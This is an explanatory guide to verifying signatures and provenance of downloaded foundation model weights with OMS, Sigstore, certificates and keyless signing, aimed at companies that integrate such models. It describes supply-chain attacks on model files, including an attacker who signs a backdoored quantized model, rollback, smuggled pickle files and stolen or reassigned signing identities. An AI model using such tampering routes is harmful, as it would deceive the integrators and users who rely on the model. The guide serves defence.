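# Verifying the signatures and provenance of third-party foundation models

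## What arrives with a signed model and what its signature claims

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that one organisation trains on broad data and many others build into their own products. Some of these models are available only through an online service. Others are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and run the model on their own machines. As with ordinary software, the downloaded files pass through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient may control. If an attacker alters a few of the numbers along the way, nobody can notice the change by reading through several gigabytes of them.

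In model signing, the organisation that releases a model adds a cryptographic signature that lets recipients check who released the files and whether anyone has changed them since. Some releases also carry provenance metadata, a record of the parent models, data, code and people behind the model. Both practices are new. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that the company signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints (saved sets of weights) it puts on the model hub Hugging Face, but the instructions in IBM's *Signature verification* still describe signing as an experimental feature.

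### One download and the parties behind it

A company that sells software to law firms might download an open-weight model from a hub to summarise contracts. The folder would contain two weight files, a configuration file that gives the network's dimensions, and a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes. It would also contain a model card, which describes the model, its intended uses and its test results, and a signature file.

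One repository on Hugging Face holds weight files of 4.99 and 1.81 gigabytes and a signature file of 10.5 kilobytes. The signature file for a Granite 4.1 model with four weight files, also on Hugging Face, is only slightly larger, at 11.1 kilobytes, because it stores only a short fingerprint for each weight file.

The company in the example is the integrator. The organisation that trained and released the model is the provider, and the hub is a distributor, which stores model files and passes them on. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls these roles model consumer, producer and distributor. Other people often modify the model before it reaches the integrator. Some fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower task. Others quantize it, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model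 fits on smaller machines. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that whoever quantizes a model is usually not the provider who signed the original. In CoSAI's scheme, anyone who makes a derived model in either way is a consumer of the old model and the producer of a new one, and is responsible for signing the new one.

The roles can also overlap in ways that are easy to miss. NVIDIA illustrates its catalog's "Signed" badge with the page for Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained, and tells users to check signatures from the catalog with NVIDIA's own certificate. The badge on that page shows that NVIDIA vouches for the files, but not whether Meta does.

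### Digest, signature, certificate, attestation

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. It is the same length for a one-page configuration file as for five gigabytes of weights. Changing a single bit of the input produces a "completely different" digest, according to a definition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists under *message digest*. Two files with the same digest are, for practical purposes, identical.

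Digests alone don't show where files came from. An integrator who records them at the first download can check later whether the files have changed. But *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that this record can't show whether the files were the right ones to begin with. Displaying the digests beside the files on the hub helps little, since an attacker who controls the hub can replace both.

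A digital signature fills this gap. The provider keeps a private key secret and hands out the matching public key. It lists the name and digest of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest with the private key. The integrator recomputes the digests from its own copy of the files, compares them with the manifest, and uses the public key to check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format that stores the manifest and its signature in one file. If both checks succeed, the integrator has the two assurances listed in NIST's *Digital Signatures* (2017): the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody has modified it since.

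A signature can be valid even if the claimed signatory did not make it. An attacker could alter the weights, sign the altered files with their own key and distribute the matching public key. The integrator therefore needs some reason to believe that a public key belongs to the provider, which a certificate can supply. A certificate is a small file that names an owner, contains the owner's public key and, according to the definitions under NIST's *certificate*, carries the signature of a certification authority, a third party that vouches that the key belongs to the owner. An integrator who relies on a certificate must therefore trust the authority that signed it.

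An attestation is a signed statement about a particular file or set of files. *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software supply chains, contrasts it with a raw signature, which is placed directly on a file or its digest. A raw signature conveys a single bit of information, and the signer and verifier have to agree beforehand on what it means, such as "we made this" or "we tested this and it is fit for use". An attestation includes the meaning in its text. Its subject identifies the files by digest, and its predicate contains whatever the author wants to assert about them. The signature then only has to show who wrote the statement.

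### Three kinds of claim, and someone to check them

CoSAI recommends that everyone involved treat these statements according to the claimant model, which Google engineers developed for public logs. In Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a claimant makes a claim in a signed statement, and a believer relies on the claim to do something they would not do if it were false. A verifier is anyone who can find out whether the claim is true, and an arbiter acts when it is false. In the running example, the provider is the claimant, the integrator is the believer, and the action is loading the model into a product that lawyers will use.

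The word "verify" has two easily confused senses here. An integrator verifies a signature by computing with keys and digests, which takes minutes and requires no judgement. In the claimant model, verifying a claim means investigating whether it is true. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* illustrates the difference with an invented phone maker, PhoneCo, that signs its software updates. By signing an update, PhoneCo asserts that it has a certain digest, that no other update has the same version number, and that it works and has no known security holes. Only PhoneCo can say with authority whether the digest belongs to a genuine release. Anyone with access to the log could look for duplicate version numbers. Judging the last assertion requires analysing the software, which PhoneCo leaves to an outside security company.

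CoSAI sorts claims about models into integrity, provenance and property claims. All of them end with the words "as attested by identity A", where A is the signer. The table shows each type of claim for the download, using an invented benchmark score, and what it would take to catch a false claim.

| Kind of claim | What the provider asserts in the example | What it takes to catch a false claim |
|---|---|---|
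| Integrity | These are the files of our model, with these digests | The provider compares the digests with its own release records |
| Provenance | We made the model by this process from these data and parent models | Someone gains access to the data, code and training records, or repeats the work |
| Property | The model scores 71 on this benchmark | Anyone with the files and the benchmark runs the test again |

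Provenance claims are much harder to test than benchmark scores. Trillian requires that a claim be falsifiable, and "we trained only on licensed text" is falsifiable in principle, but an integrator who has only the finished weights has little chance of refuting it. A claim such as "this model is safe", which could easily appear in a model card, arguably isn't falsifiable until someone says what would count against it.

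The signature file in the example probably contains only an integrity claim, because signed provenance attestations were still planned for future releases of the OMS software when CoSAI published its paper in September 2025. But the signature may cover more than the weights. IBM's instructions have the user check the whole folder except Git's own bookkeeping files, so the check includes the model card. On the page for IBM's *granite-4.0-h-1b-base*, the card and the signature file both last changed under the message "model card update", as one would expect if editing the card invalidates the old signature. So if the provider signs the whole folder, the integrator can hold the provider to the card's text, including the score of 71. However, the integrator doesn't get the score as a separate field that software could compare with a rule.

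### A valid signature on a false claim

Suppose the model's true benchmark score is 58, but the card reports a different one. Perhaps some of the test questions were in the training data, or an employee copied the wrong number into the card. The provider signs the folder anyway. The integrator downloads it, recomputes the digests, checks the certificate and sees that verification succeeded. The card is still wrong even though every step worked, because the signature is computed from the card's bytes, without running the benchmark.

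*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a statement, but not whether the statement is true or whether the signer left something out. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software-distribution tools, and they write about record-keeping for coding agents, but the same limit applies to signed models. Omissions may matter more in practice than false statements. For example, a model card can be accurate in every line but fail to mention the parent model from which the provider took most of the weights.

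Signature verification succeeds for dishonest signers just as it does for careless ones. Liu and Tsai consider an attacker who quantizes a provider's model, plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off) and signs the result. The signature is valid, but it proves only that the file came from whoever holds the key. The attacker hopes that an integrator will mistake it for proof that the file is a faithful copy of the provider's model. PhoneCo worries about key theft because a thief could also produce valid signatures with a stolen key.

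A signature on a false claim is still useful because it shows who is responsible for the claim. NIST's *digital signature* reproduces the definition in the current US signature standard, which includes "signatory non-repudiation", meaning that a signer cannot plausibly deny afterwards having signed. If an integrator reruns the benchmark and gets 58, the signature is evidence of who claimed 71. CoSAI's procedure relies on this. The integrator first decides whether it trusts the signer, then validates the signature, then believes the contents. If a claim proves false, it trusts that signer less in future. The procedure is sensible, but it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for finding false claims; CoSAI says only that distributors may check some claims independently. CoSAI also suggests in the same paper that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".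 This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because signing a false test score makes a producer easier to blame.

How thoroughly the integrator should check a claim before relying on it depends on what it stands to lose if the claim is false. Trillian distinguishes "trust but verify", where the believer acts at once and counts on someone to catch false claims later, from "verify before use". The software company might reasonably rely on the card to build an internal prototype, then rerun the benchmark on its own before any law firm sees the product.

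### From signing to verification

Even an honest provider's integrity claim covers only part of the model's life. CoSAI defines the guarantee to mean that nobody tampered with the files after the producer assembled and signed them and before the consumer verified the signature.

```
training > packaging > SIGNING > upload > hub > download > VERIFICATION > storage > loading
                       |----- stretch that the signature covers ------|
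```

Inside this stretch, the protection is strong. If a hub operator or an intruder in the hub's systems changes even one byte of a weight file, the integrator's check will fail. CoSAI calls the risk of a distributor altering the model "completely eliminated", which is fair provided that the integrator actually runs the check and insists on the right signer. A distributor can still do harm without altering anything, either by withholding the signature file or by serving an older release that has a known flaw but a valid signature. Nesbitt describes how the second method, called a rollback attack, works against software packages, and how some update systems block it with version numbers that can only increase.

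A signature doesn't cover anything that happened before signing, and providers differ in how much they do before they sign. NVIDIA signs after training, optimisation and packaging, just before it publishes a model in its catalog. If an insider swaps the weights between the end of training and signing, the signature will be valid for the swapped weights and the customer's check will pass. To address this insider threat, CoSAI asks producers to sign as early as possible and to add a second attestation at publication. The two can then mark the start and end of the period in between, but if packaging changes the bytes, the digests won't match and the provider needs a further statement to connect them. Even early signing depends on the security of the training infrastructure. In announcing the first stable version of the model-signing software, Google recommends signing during training and checking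 before every use, and says users can then trust the model as long as nobody has compromised that infrastructure.

The integrator is responsible for protecting the model between download and loading. Suppose a company verifies the download on Monday, copies the folder to a shared drive, and starts its servers from that drive on Thursday. Anyone with write access has had three days to change the weights, and Monday's check can't detect changes made after it. A second check on Thursday would catch them, because the signature has not expired. CoSAI therefore advises integrators to verify the model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

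## Checking that the files are the ones that were signed

To check its download, the company in the running example needs the model folder, the signature file and a program that compares the two. The signature file follows the OMS format, which places the manifest (the list of files and their digests) inside several older, general-purpose formats.

### Inside the signature file

Before signing the manifest, the signing program puts it into a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same bytes to sign. It can also cut very large files into pieces and compute one digest per piece, which lets several processor cores share the work.

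OMS writes the manifest as a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Like other attestations, the statement has a subject and a predicate. The reference program for OMS is *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The program's documentation describes the subject as a list of file paths and digests. The developers hope to store model card information in the predicate later.

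The statement and its signature go into a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), a small wrapper format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that without it, the provider would have to publish the manifest and the signature as two files.

The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material for checking the signature. If the provider signed with an ordinary key, that material is the public key or a chain of certificates. In keyless signing, the provider uses a throwaway key and a short-lived certificate tied to an existing account. The bundle contains that certificate and details of an entry in a transparency log, a public append-only record of signing events.

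```
model.sig (Sigstore bundle)
|-- public key, certificates, or certificate and log entry
`-- DSSE envelope
    |-- signature over the statement
    `-- in-toto statement (the manifest)
        |-- weights-1.safetensors    digest
        |-- weights-2.safetensors    digest
        |-- config.json              digest
        |-- tokenizer.json           digest
        `-- README.md (model card)   digest
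```

A separate signature file works with every model format. CoSAI considered storing the signature inside the model files instead, but developers would then have to adapt each format, and new ones keep appearing.

### One signature for the whole folder

A signed manifest prevents files from different versions from being mixed, because one signature covers the exact combination. If the provider signed each file separately, the integrator would have to fetch and check five signatures for the example model, and five valid signatures wouldn't show that the files belong together. Suppose the provider changes the tokenizer between versions 1.0 and 1.1. An attacker, or a faulty download script, could combine the new weights with the old tokenizer. Every file would have a valid signature, but the model would receive the wrong numbers for many words. Red Hat calls this mixing of signed files the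 main weakness of per-file signing.

The alternative is to pack the model into a single archive and sign that. The integrator then has to download and hash the whole archive even if it needs only part of the model, and the provider has to hash everything again after editing one line of a configuration file. (Ordinary hash functions can process the archive piece by piece, so checking the signature doesn't require loading the whole model into memory, although Red Hat says it does.) With a manifest, the provider has to rehash only the edited file and then sign the manifest again. CoSAI adds that when a hub offers the same weights in several formats, a manifest lets an integrator check only the files it uses.

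### The state of the specification and the tool

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) formalised OMS in June 2025, but some of it is unfinished. Maruseac and colleagues list an optional section for custom fields that software did not yet support.

The model-signing program is a Python package. As of May 2026, the latest version on the package index was 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025. Sigstore promised a stable programming interface with version 1.0, but the package page lists the software as "Alpha", an early stage of development.

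Sigstore's *Releases*, the project's change log, describes a bug in version 1.0 of the command-line program. The program could fail to verify a model but still print that verification had passed and return the exit code for success. Automated pipelines usually act on the exit code, so a pipeline built on that version could have loaded an altered model without anyone noticing. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, so integrators have reason to check which version they use. They can also guard against similar faults by damaging a test file on purpose and confirming that their pipeline stops.

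Version 1.0.1 also restored support for signatures from the experimental version 0.2, because providers had already put some into production. The program reproduces the old behaviour "bug for bug" for these signatures. NVIDIA was signing models before the OMS announcement, so some older signatures in its catalog may be from version 0.2.

An attacker could replace the verification program, since it is also downloaded. NVIDIA recommends installing it with pip, Python's package installer, in hash-checking mode, which compares the package with a digest that the user supplies.

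### Verification, step by step

The procedure has five steps:

1. The integrator tells the program whose signature to expect, by naming an account or supplying a key or certificate.
2. The program checks the signature on the manifest against that expectation. For keyless signing, it also checks that Sigstore's certification authority issued the certificate and that the transparency log contains the signing event.
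3. It extracts the expected digests from the manifest.
4. It computes new digests from the files on disk.
5. It compares the two lists and rejects the model if they differ anywhere.

The signature check has to come before the comparison, because until then anyone could have written the manifest. An attacker who alters the weights can easily write the new digests into the manifest, and then steps 3 to 5 would succeed and only step 2 would fail. Step 2 would fail even if the attacker signed the new manifest with their own key, as long as the integrator had named the right signer in step 1. The program has no default signer because no single choice would suit everyone, and the next section discusses how to choose a signer.

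Step 4 works only if both sides compute digests the same way. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, users should apply the same configuration for signing and verification, including the same list of files to leave out. The program has detected the hashing method automatically since version 0.3.1, which removes one source of false alarms.

### Four changes to the example model

If a faulty disk or an intruder changes one byte in the second weight file, the signature on the manifest is still valid, but the file's new digest differs from the signed one and the program rejects the model. It also rejects the model if a file is missing. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user signs a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deletes `config.json` and runs the check again, which fails with the message "Signature mismatch". The wording is slightly misleading, because the mismatch is in the files.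 Version 1.1.0 added details of the cause, so the company can tell a damaged weight file from a missing configuration file.

**An added file.** An intruder might leave the signed files alone and add another, such as a second set of weights in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. By default, this check should fail too, because the program lists every file in the folder and finds one that isn't in the signed manifest. But version 1.1.0 added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that makes the program skip such files so that a company can keep its own notes or settings beside the model. The option also lets the intruder's file through, which could do harm if the loading software opens it. Keeping the company's files in another folder avoids the problem. CoSAI suggests that hubs could also reject models containing files that the manifest doesn't list.

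The program skips Git's bookkeeping files by default, and a provider can exclude others when it signs. One example in Sigstore's documentation excludes `README.md`, which contains the model card on Hugging Face. If the provider in the running example had done this, anyone could change the card's benchmark score from 71 to 91 and the check would still succeed. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer ignored, and the program can skip them automatically during verification. An integrator that relies on the card should therefore check that record or confirm that the manifest lists the card. Skipping a file only at verification is less dangerous because the signed manifest would contain an entry that the new list lacks, so the comparison should fail.

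**Code or templates fetched at load time.** The verification program can't check files that are downloaded only when the model loads. Red Hat notes that many machine-learning systems load components dynamically, including vocabularies from outside the model. A configuration file might also tell the loading software to fetch Python code from an online repository, or a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads. Verification succeeds because the configuration file is in the manifest and its digest matches. But the signature covers the repository's address and not its contents, so whoever controls the repository can change the code or template at any time.

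The company can close this last gap by downloading the code once, reviewing it, storing it with the model and cutting the server off from the internet while the model loads. The provider's manifest doesn't list the stored code, so the company can first verify the provider's files, then sign the whole folder, including the code, with its own key and have its servers check that signature.

### How IBM and NVIDIA have users verify their models

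IBM signs its Granite models with the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and its instructions specify both that account and the IBM login service that authenticates it. The user first runs three Git commands to fetch the full weight files, because Git's extension for large files can leave short text pointers in their place. Anyone who skips the commands may hash the pointers instead, and verification will then fail even though nobody has tampered with the model.

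IBM's verification command ignores only `.git` and `.gitattributes`, so IBM asks users to check first that they haven't added, removed or modified any files. IBM also warns that the experimental feature may change in ways that break existing set-ups, which is a good reason to pin the version of the verification program. The text of IBM's instructions names version 1.0.1, but the installation command installs 1.1.1. Both versions contain the fix for the false success message.

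NVIDIA uses a certificate instead of an account. To verify a model from the NGC catalog, the user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately, then runs the verification program. The command in NVIDIA's original announcement doesn't specify a signing method, and the current program defaults to keyless signing. The command in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* specifies the certificate method, so it is safer to copy.

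This documentation is for NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made containers for running models. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, but a NIM container downloads the model's weights from the catalog. To find the right signature, the user looks up the container's model profile, which has a 64-character identifier, and reads the matching catalog version from a file inside the container. The user then downloads that version and its signature and verifies them.

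However, these steps verify a second copy of the model in a new folder, not the copy that the container downloaded. A successful check therefore shows only that the catalog supplied genuine files to the new folder. The container compares its own files with checksums, but NVIDIA describes this as separate from signature verification. To get the same assurance about the running product, the company would have to verify the container's own copy or make the container load the verified one.

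NVIDIA's command also allows symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to files stored elsewhere. Verification then depends on files outside the model folder, and someone may be able to change those later without touching the folder. The company verifying the model should protect the linked files as carefully as those in the folder.

### When to check, and the gap that remains

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time someone uses the model, including when they upload it to a hub, select it for deployment or build another model from it. The natural times for the company to check are after downloading the files, after copying them to internal storage, and just before loading the model.

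Downloaded files still need to be checked even if the connection was encrypted. Sharif explains in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that encryption protects a download in transit but not after the connection ends. It also doesn't protect against files that someone altered on the hub before the download. A second check after the files are copied to internal storage catches incomplete transfers and version mix-ups before the files spread to many servers.

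The last check, just before loading, is the most valuable of the three because it also catches everything the earlier ones would have caught. The earlier checks mostly save trouble and help locate where a change happened. Threats inside the company are realistic enough to justify repeating the check. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the case of an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The last check is possible only if the company keeps the signature file with the model when it copies the folder.

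The verification program reads the weights from disk to compute their digests, and the loading software then reads them again, so someone with write access could swap the files between the two reads. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The usual defence is to put the files where nobody can write to them from before the check starts until loading has finished, for example on a drive that the servers can only read.

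Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, also describe an attack at a later stage. Large models usually run on GPUs, processors built for doing many calculations at once, which have their own memory. If the main processor (CPU) checks the model, an attacker with access to GPU memory or the connection between the two processors could alter the weights after the check. Such an attacker already has deep access to the machine, so the shared drive is probably the more urgent worry for most companies. Spoczynski and Melara also warn that operators may be tempted to avoid repeating slow checks by storing a "verified" result and reusing it, though the files may have changed since.

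### How long a check takes

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Reading it takes 70 seconds from a drive that delivers 2 GB per second, and almost 12 minutes from a network drive that delivers 0.2 GB per second. Hashing the files requires reading every byte, so the check takes at least this long, and longer if the processor hashes more slowly than the drive reads.

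Published hashing speeds differ widely. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model of about 8.6 GB, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the algorithm. Spoczynski and Melara estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB each. An older description of Sigstore's model-signing program gives 1.8 seconds for verifying a 14 GB model but doesn't name the hardware. The table converts each figure into a speed and applies it to the 140 GB model.

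| Source of the figure | Implied speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and Ghodsi, slowest CPU result | 0.33 GB per second | 7 minutes |
| Spoczynski and Melara, estimate for 10,000 models | 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second | 50 to 100 seconds |
| Sigstore, 14 GB model | 7.8 GB per second | 18 seconds |

Spoczynski and Melara also write that a single 100 GB model "can require several minutes". This is hard to reconcile with their larger estimate, which implies that 100 GB would take between 36 and 72 seconds. An integrator should time the checks on its own hardware before deciding that they are too slow.

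A check that takes a minute or two hardly matters to a company that restarts its contract-summarising servers once a week. The delay matters more to a service that adds servers whenever traffic rises, because each new server would have to finish the check before handling requests.

### Hashing on the GPU

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, loads the weights into GPU memory and computes their digest there, so the bytes it checks are the ones the model will run with. This removes the second read from disk and the gap between the two reads.

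The main obstacle to hashing the weights on a GPU is that a standard hash function processes its input in order. Each step depends on the result of the one before, which would leave most of the GPU idle. Sentry instead cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them all in parallel. It then hashes the digests together in pairs, repeating until one digest is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and changing any block changes the final digest.

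A loaded model's layers are scattered across GPU memory. One version of Sentry copies them into a single region before hashing them, which takes another 8.6 GB of memory for GPT2-XL. A second version computes a separate digest for each layer, which helps identify changed layers. A third hashes the layers in place. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL and was the fastest in most tests.

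On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, this third version ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The highest figure comes from SHA3, a hash function that the CPU computes slowly. The speedups were smaller for SHA-256, which Maruseac and colleagues give as their example for OMS, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. They ranged from 1.1 to 30 across all three versions. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached a speedup of 52 with SHA-256 on GPT2-XL. The CPU in these comparisons hashed the data sequentially, so dividing the work among many cores would narrow the gap.

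These results may not carry over to a 140 GB model. GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, has 1.6 billion weights, about one forty-fourth as many as a 70-billion-weight model. The larger model would need at least three RTX A6000s, which have 48 GB of memory each, but Gan and Ghodsi ran their tests on one GPU at a time. Sentry also runs only on NVIDIA hardware so far.

A bigger obstacle for integrators is that Sentry can't check the signatures that IBM and NVIDIA already publish. An OMS manifest contains digests of the files on disk, while Sentry uses a different method to compute its digest from the weights in GPU memory, so the provider would have to publish a second signature for Sentry. The integrator would still need the ordinary check for the configuration file, the tokenizer and the model card.

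Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar system for Intel GPUs, with added hardware protection. Intel's TDX technology isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the computer, and a planned extension, TDX Connect, would bring the GPU inside the same protected area. Attackers who control the host system could then neither interfere with the check nor alter the weights afterwards. Tamper-proof verification depends on that extension, so on current hardware the design offers only faster hashing.

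Their evidence for the speed is also weaker than Gan and Ghodsi's. They say the time for a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, but elsewhere describe their work as showing "the potential for significant performance improvements". Parts of the design also reopen the gap between checking and loading that it is meant to close. Their sample code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it. For models too large for GPU memory, the program loads one piece, hashes it and deletes it before loading the next, so it has to load every piece again before the model can run. For now, a read-only drive and an ordinary check before loading are probably the better choice for most integrators.

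### Weaker checks

Many integrators will encounter simpler checks long before they see a signed model. The most common is a digest on the download page, which reliably catches a damaged download but doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the page. Gan and Ghodsi are similarly wary of the checksums that providers put in model cards, because users have no certain way to confirm them. A digest is more useful if the integrator gets it by a separate route, such as a contract or the provider's own website.

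A second option is to pin a repository commit. Hubs such as Hugging Face keep models in Git repositories, where each saved state, or commit, has an identifier computed from its contents and history. The company can record the identifier of the version it tested and always request that one. This takes little effort, and if someone later takes over the provider's account and uploads altered weights, the company's servers will keep using the version it tested. However, the identifier doesn't show who made the commit or whether the files were genuine when the company first chose them. If a download tool requests the commit but doesn't recompute the digests, the company is also trusting the hub to send the right files.

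Companies that distribute models inside container images can pin the image's digest in a similar way. The digest covers everything in the image, including the software that runs the model, which a model signature usually leaves out. It does not cover anything the container downloads later. For a NIM container, the digest fixes the file that lists which weights to fetch, but it protects the weights only if the image also contains their checksums. NVIDIA's example refers to the image by the tag "latest" instead of a digest, and a tag can later point to a different image.

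An integrator can also rely on a check by the hub. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how hubs could verify signatures when a provider uploads a model and show the result on the model's page. Users could then decide whether to repeat the check. A user who doesn't repeat it has to trust the hub, which signing was meant to make unnecessary.

None of these measures identifies the provider, but they work well once a signature check has done so. The company can verify the provider's signature on the first download, then record the commit or digest and check later copies against it. Red Hat's build of the signing program supports this with a command that prints one digest for a whole model folder. Red Hat's *Model Transparency* labels this build a technology preview. The build can also sign container images and check whether a local folder matches a signed image, which would help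 a company that receives its models in containers but runs them from ordinary folders.

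## Deciding whose signature to accept

The verification program checks the files against whichever signer the integrator specifies. If the company in the running example specified an attacker's key by mistake, files signed by the attacker would pass verification. OMS lets providers sign with a bare key, with a certificate, or keylessly through an existing account. The methods differ mainly in whom the integrator has to trust and what happens if a key or account is stolen.

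### A bare public key

The integrator saves the provider's public key and uses it to check the signature on every release. No outside authority takes part, so the integrator relies only on the provider keeping the private key secure and on having the right public key.

Getting the right public key is the hard part. A key stored beside the model on a hub gives no protection against an attacker who controls the hub, because the attacker can replace it, just as they could replace a digest. The company could instead take the key from the provider's website, then compare the key's digest with one printed in the contract or read out over the phone. This works well with one or two suppliers but gets tedious with thirty.

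A bare key has no expiry date and no authority can cancel it, so after a theft the provider has to reach every integrator and persuade them to delete it. In the failure Nesbitt describes, the provider keeps its one key online so that the build system can sign releases automatically, and anyone who breaks into that system can then sign whatever they like. Special hardware reduces the risk. According to Sigstore's release notes, version 1.1.0 of the model-signing program added support for PKCS #11 devices, which typically hold a key and sign with it without releasing it. An intruder could still use the device while inside the provider's network, but couldn't take the key away.

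### A certificate chain

Certification authorities usually work in a chain. A root authority signs the certificates of intermediate authorities, which sign the provider's certificate. The integrator stores the root's certificate as its trust anchor, which it accepts without further proof, and the program follows the chain from the provider's certificate up to the root. The provider can later replace its signing key without integrators having to do anything, because the new certificate leads to the same root.

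In return, the integrator has to trust every authority under that root. In October 2026, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported the compromise of eight intermediate authorities belonging to the Indian company eMudhra, including two for signing code. eMudhra had generated private keys that were tiny whole numbers, so anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates since April 2025. Chrome and Mozilla blocked the certificates within three hours, but Hackaday expects the problem to linger in software other than browsers. That would include a company's own script for verifying models.

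A narrow trust anchor limits this exposure. NVIDIA's verification command takes a certificate file but no owner's name, so the certificates in the file determine whose signatures it accepts. If the file contains only NVIDIA's certificate, the check is as strict as checking against a bare key. If someone replaced that certificate with a commercial authority's root certificate, a signature from any of that authority's code-signing customers might pass.

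Under NVIDIA's instructions, the user also downloads the certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the model and the signature. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three with a matching set. The company can avoid this by downloading the certificate once, confirming its digest with NVIDIA by another route, and reusing the saved copy. But an authority may revoke the certificate if its private key is stolen, and the saved copy won't show that, so the company also has to check for revocations periodically.

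### Keyless signing, step by step

Sigstore made keyless signing its default because keys are hard to manage securely and most developers already have a trusted account. Suppose an employee of the provider signs the example model at 14:00 with the Google account releases@provider.example.

1. The signing program creates a key pair in memory. The private key never reaches the disk.
2. The employee logs in to Google, which returns a token, a short signed message that contains the account's address and identifies Google as the issuer. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a widely used login standard.
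3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. It also signs the account identifier from the token to prove that it holds the private key. Fulcio checks Google's signature on the token, then checks the proof.
4. Fulcio records the certificate in a public certificate log and issues it. The certificate contains the public key, the account's address and the issuer, and it expires at 14:10.
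5. The program signs the manifest at 14:01 and deletes the private key.
6. It sends the signature, the certificate and a digest to Rekor, a separate log for signatures. Rekor returns a signed timestamp.

Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* covers steps 3 and 4 in more detail, and Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives the ten-minute lifetime.

The timestamp is necessary because almost every integrator will check the model after 14:10, when the certificate has expired. Rekor's entry shows that the signature already existed at 14:01. Some set-ups use a separate timestamping service instead, but Sigstore points out that such a service only dates signatures, while Rekor also publishes them.

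The integrator now depends on the provider's control of its account, on Google, on Fulcio and on Rekor. It also needs genuine copies of Fulcio's and Rekor's public keys. The program gets these through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software updates securely. Five people from different companies and universities hold Sigstore's top-level keys. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which three of five must sign any change.

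Some organisations run their own Sigstore service. To use one, the user fetches an initial root file once, and TUF then handles key changes automatically, according to *rh model signing*, the PyPI download page for Red Hat's build of the program. That first file needs as much care as a bare key.

The integrator needs to know only the signing account and its issuer. IBM publishes both on its own website and hosts its models on Hugging Face, so an intruder at Hugging Face can't alter the instructions. IBM writes the account in lower case in its text but with capitals in its command. Copying the command is safer, since software that compares names exactly may treat the two as different.

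### Why the rule needs both the account and the issuer

Anyone with an account at an issuer that Sigstore accepts, such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, can get a certificate from Fulcio. Suppose an attacker alters the example model's weights and signs the result through an ordinary Google account. Google's token and Fulcio's certificate are both genuine, Rekor's entry has the right time, and every digest matches the manifest. The only sign of trouble is the email address in the certificate, so a rule that accepts any valid Sigstore signature would accept the altered model.

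A rule that specifies only the address has a different weakness. The issuer decides who may log in as releases@provider.example, and some issuers may check this less carefully than others. If one of them issued tokens for addresses it hadn't confirmed, an attacker could get a certificate with the provider's exact address.

| What the company's rule requires | Who can make a signature that passes |
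|---|---|
| Any valid Sigstore signature | Anyone with an account at an accepted issuer |
| Issuer is Google | Anyone with a Google account |
| Address is releases@provider.example | The provider, and anyone who gets some accepted issuer to vouch for that address |
| Address contains "provider", issuer is Google | The provider's whole staff, and anyone who registers a similar address |
| Address is releases@provider.example, issuer is Google | Whoever controls that one account |

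OpenSSF's model-signing commands for keyless signatures include both values, as do the commands for Sigstore's general Python tool. Sigstore's threat model suggests that a company check whether an issuer verifies its users' identities, and how it handles stolen accounts, before adding that issuer to its list.

### Names that change hands

Even an exact match can identify the wrong party if the name has a new owner. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports such a case at npm, a large registry of JavaScript packages. Maintainers could authorise a GitHub repository to publish a package, and npm stored only the repository's name. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could take the old name and publish new versions of the package. Those versions had valid provenance attestations naming the stranger's repository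 as their origin. Since that repository had the expected name, a check of name and issuer would presumably have succeeded.

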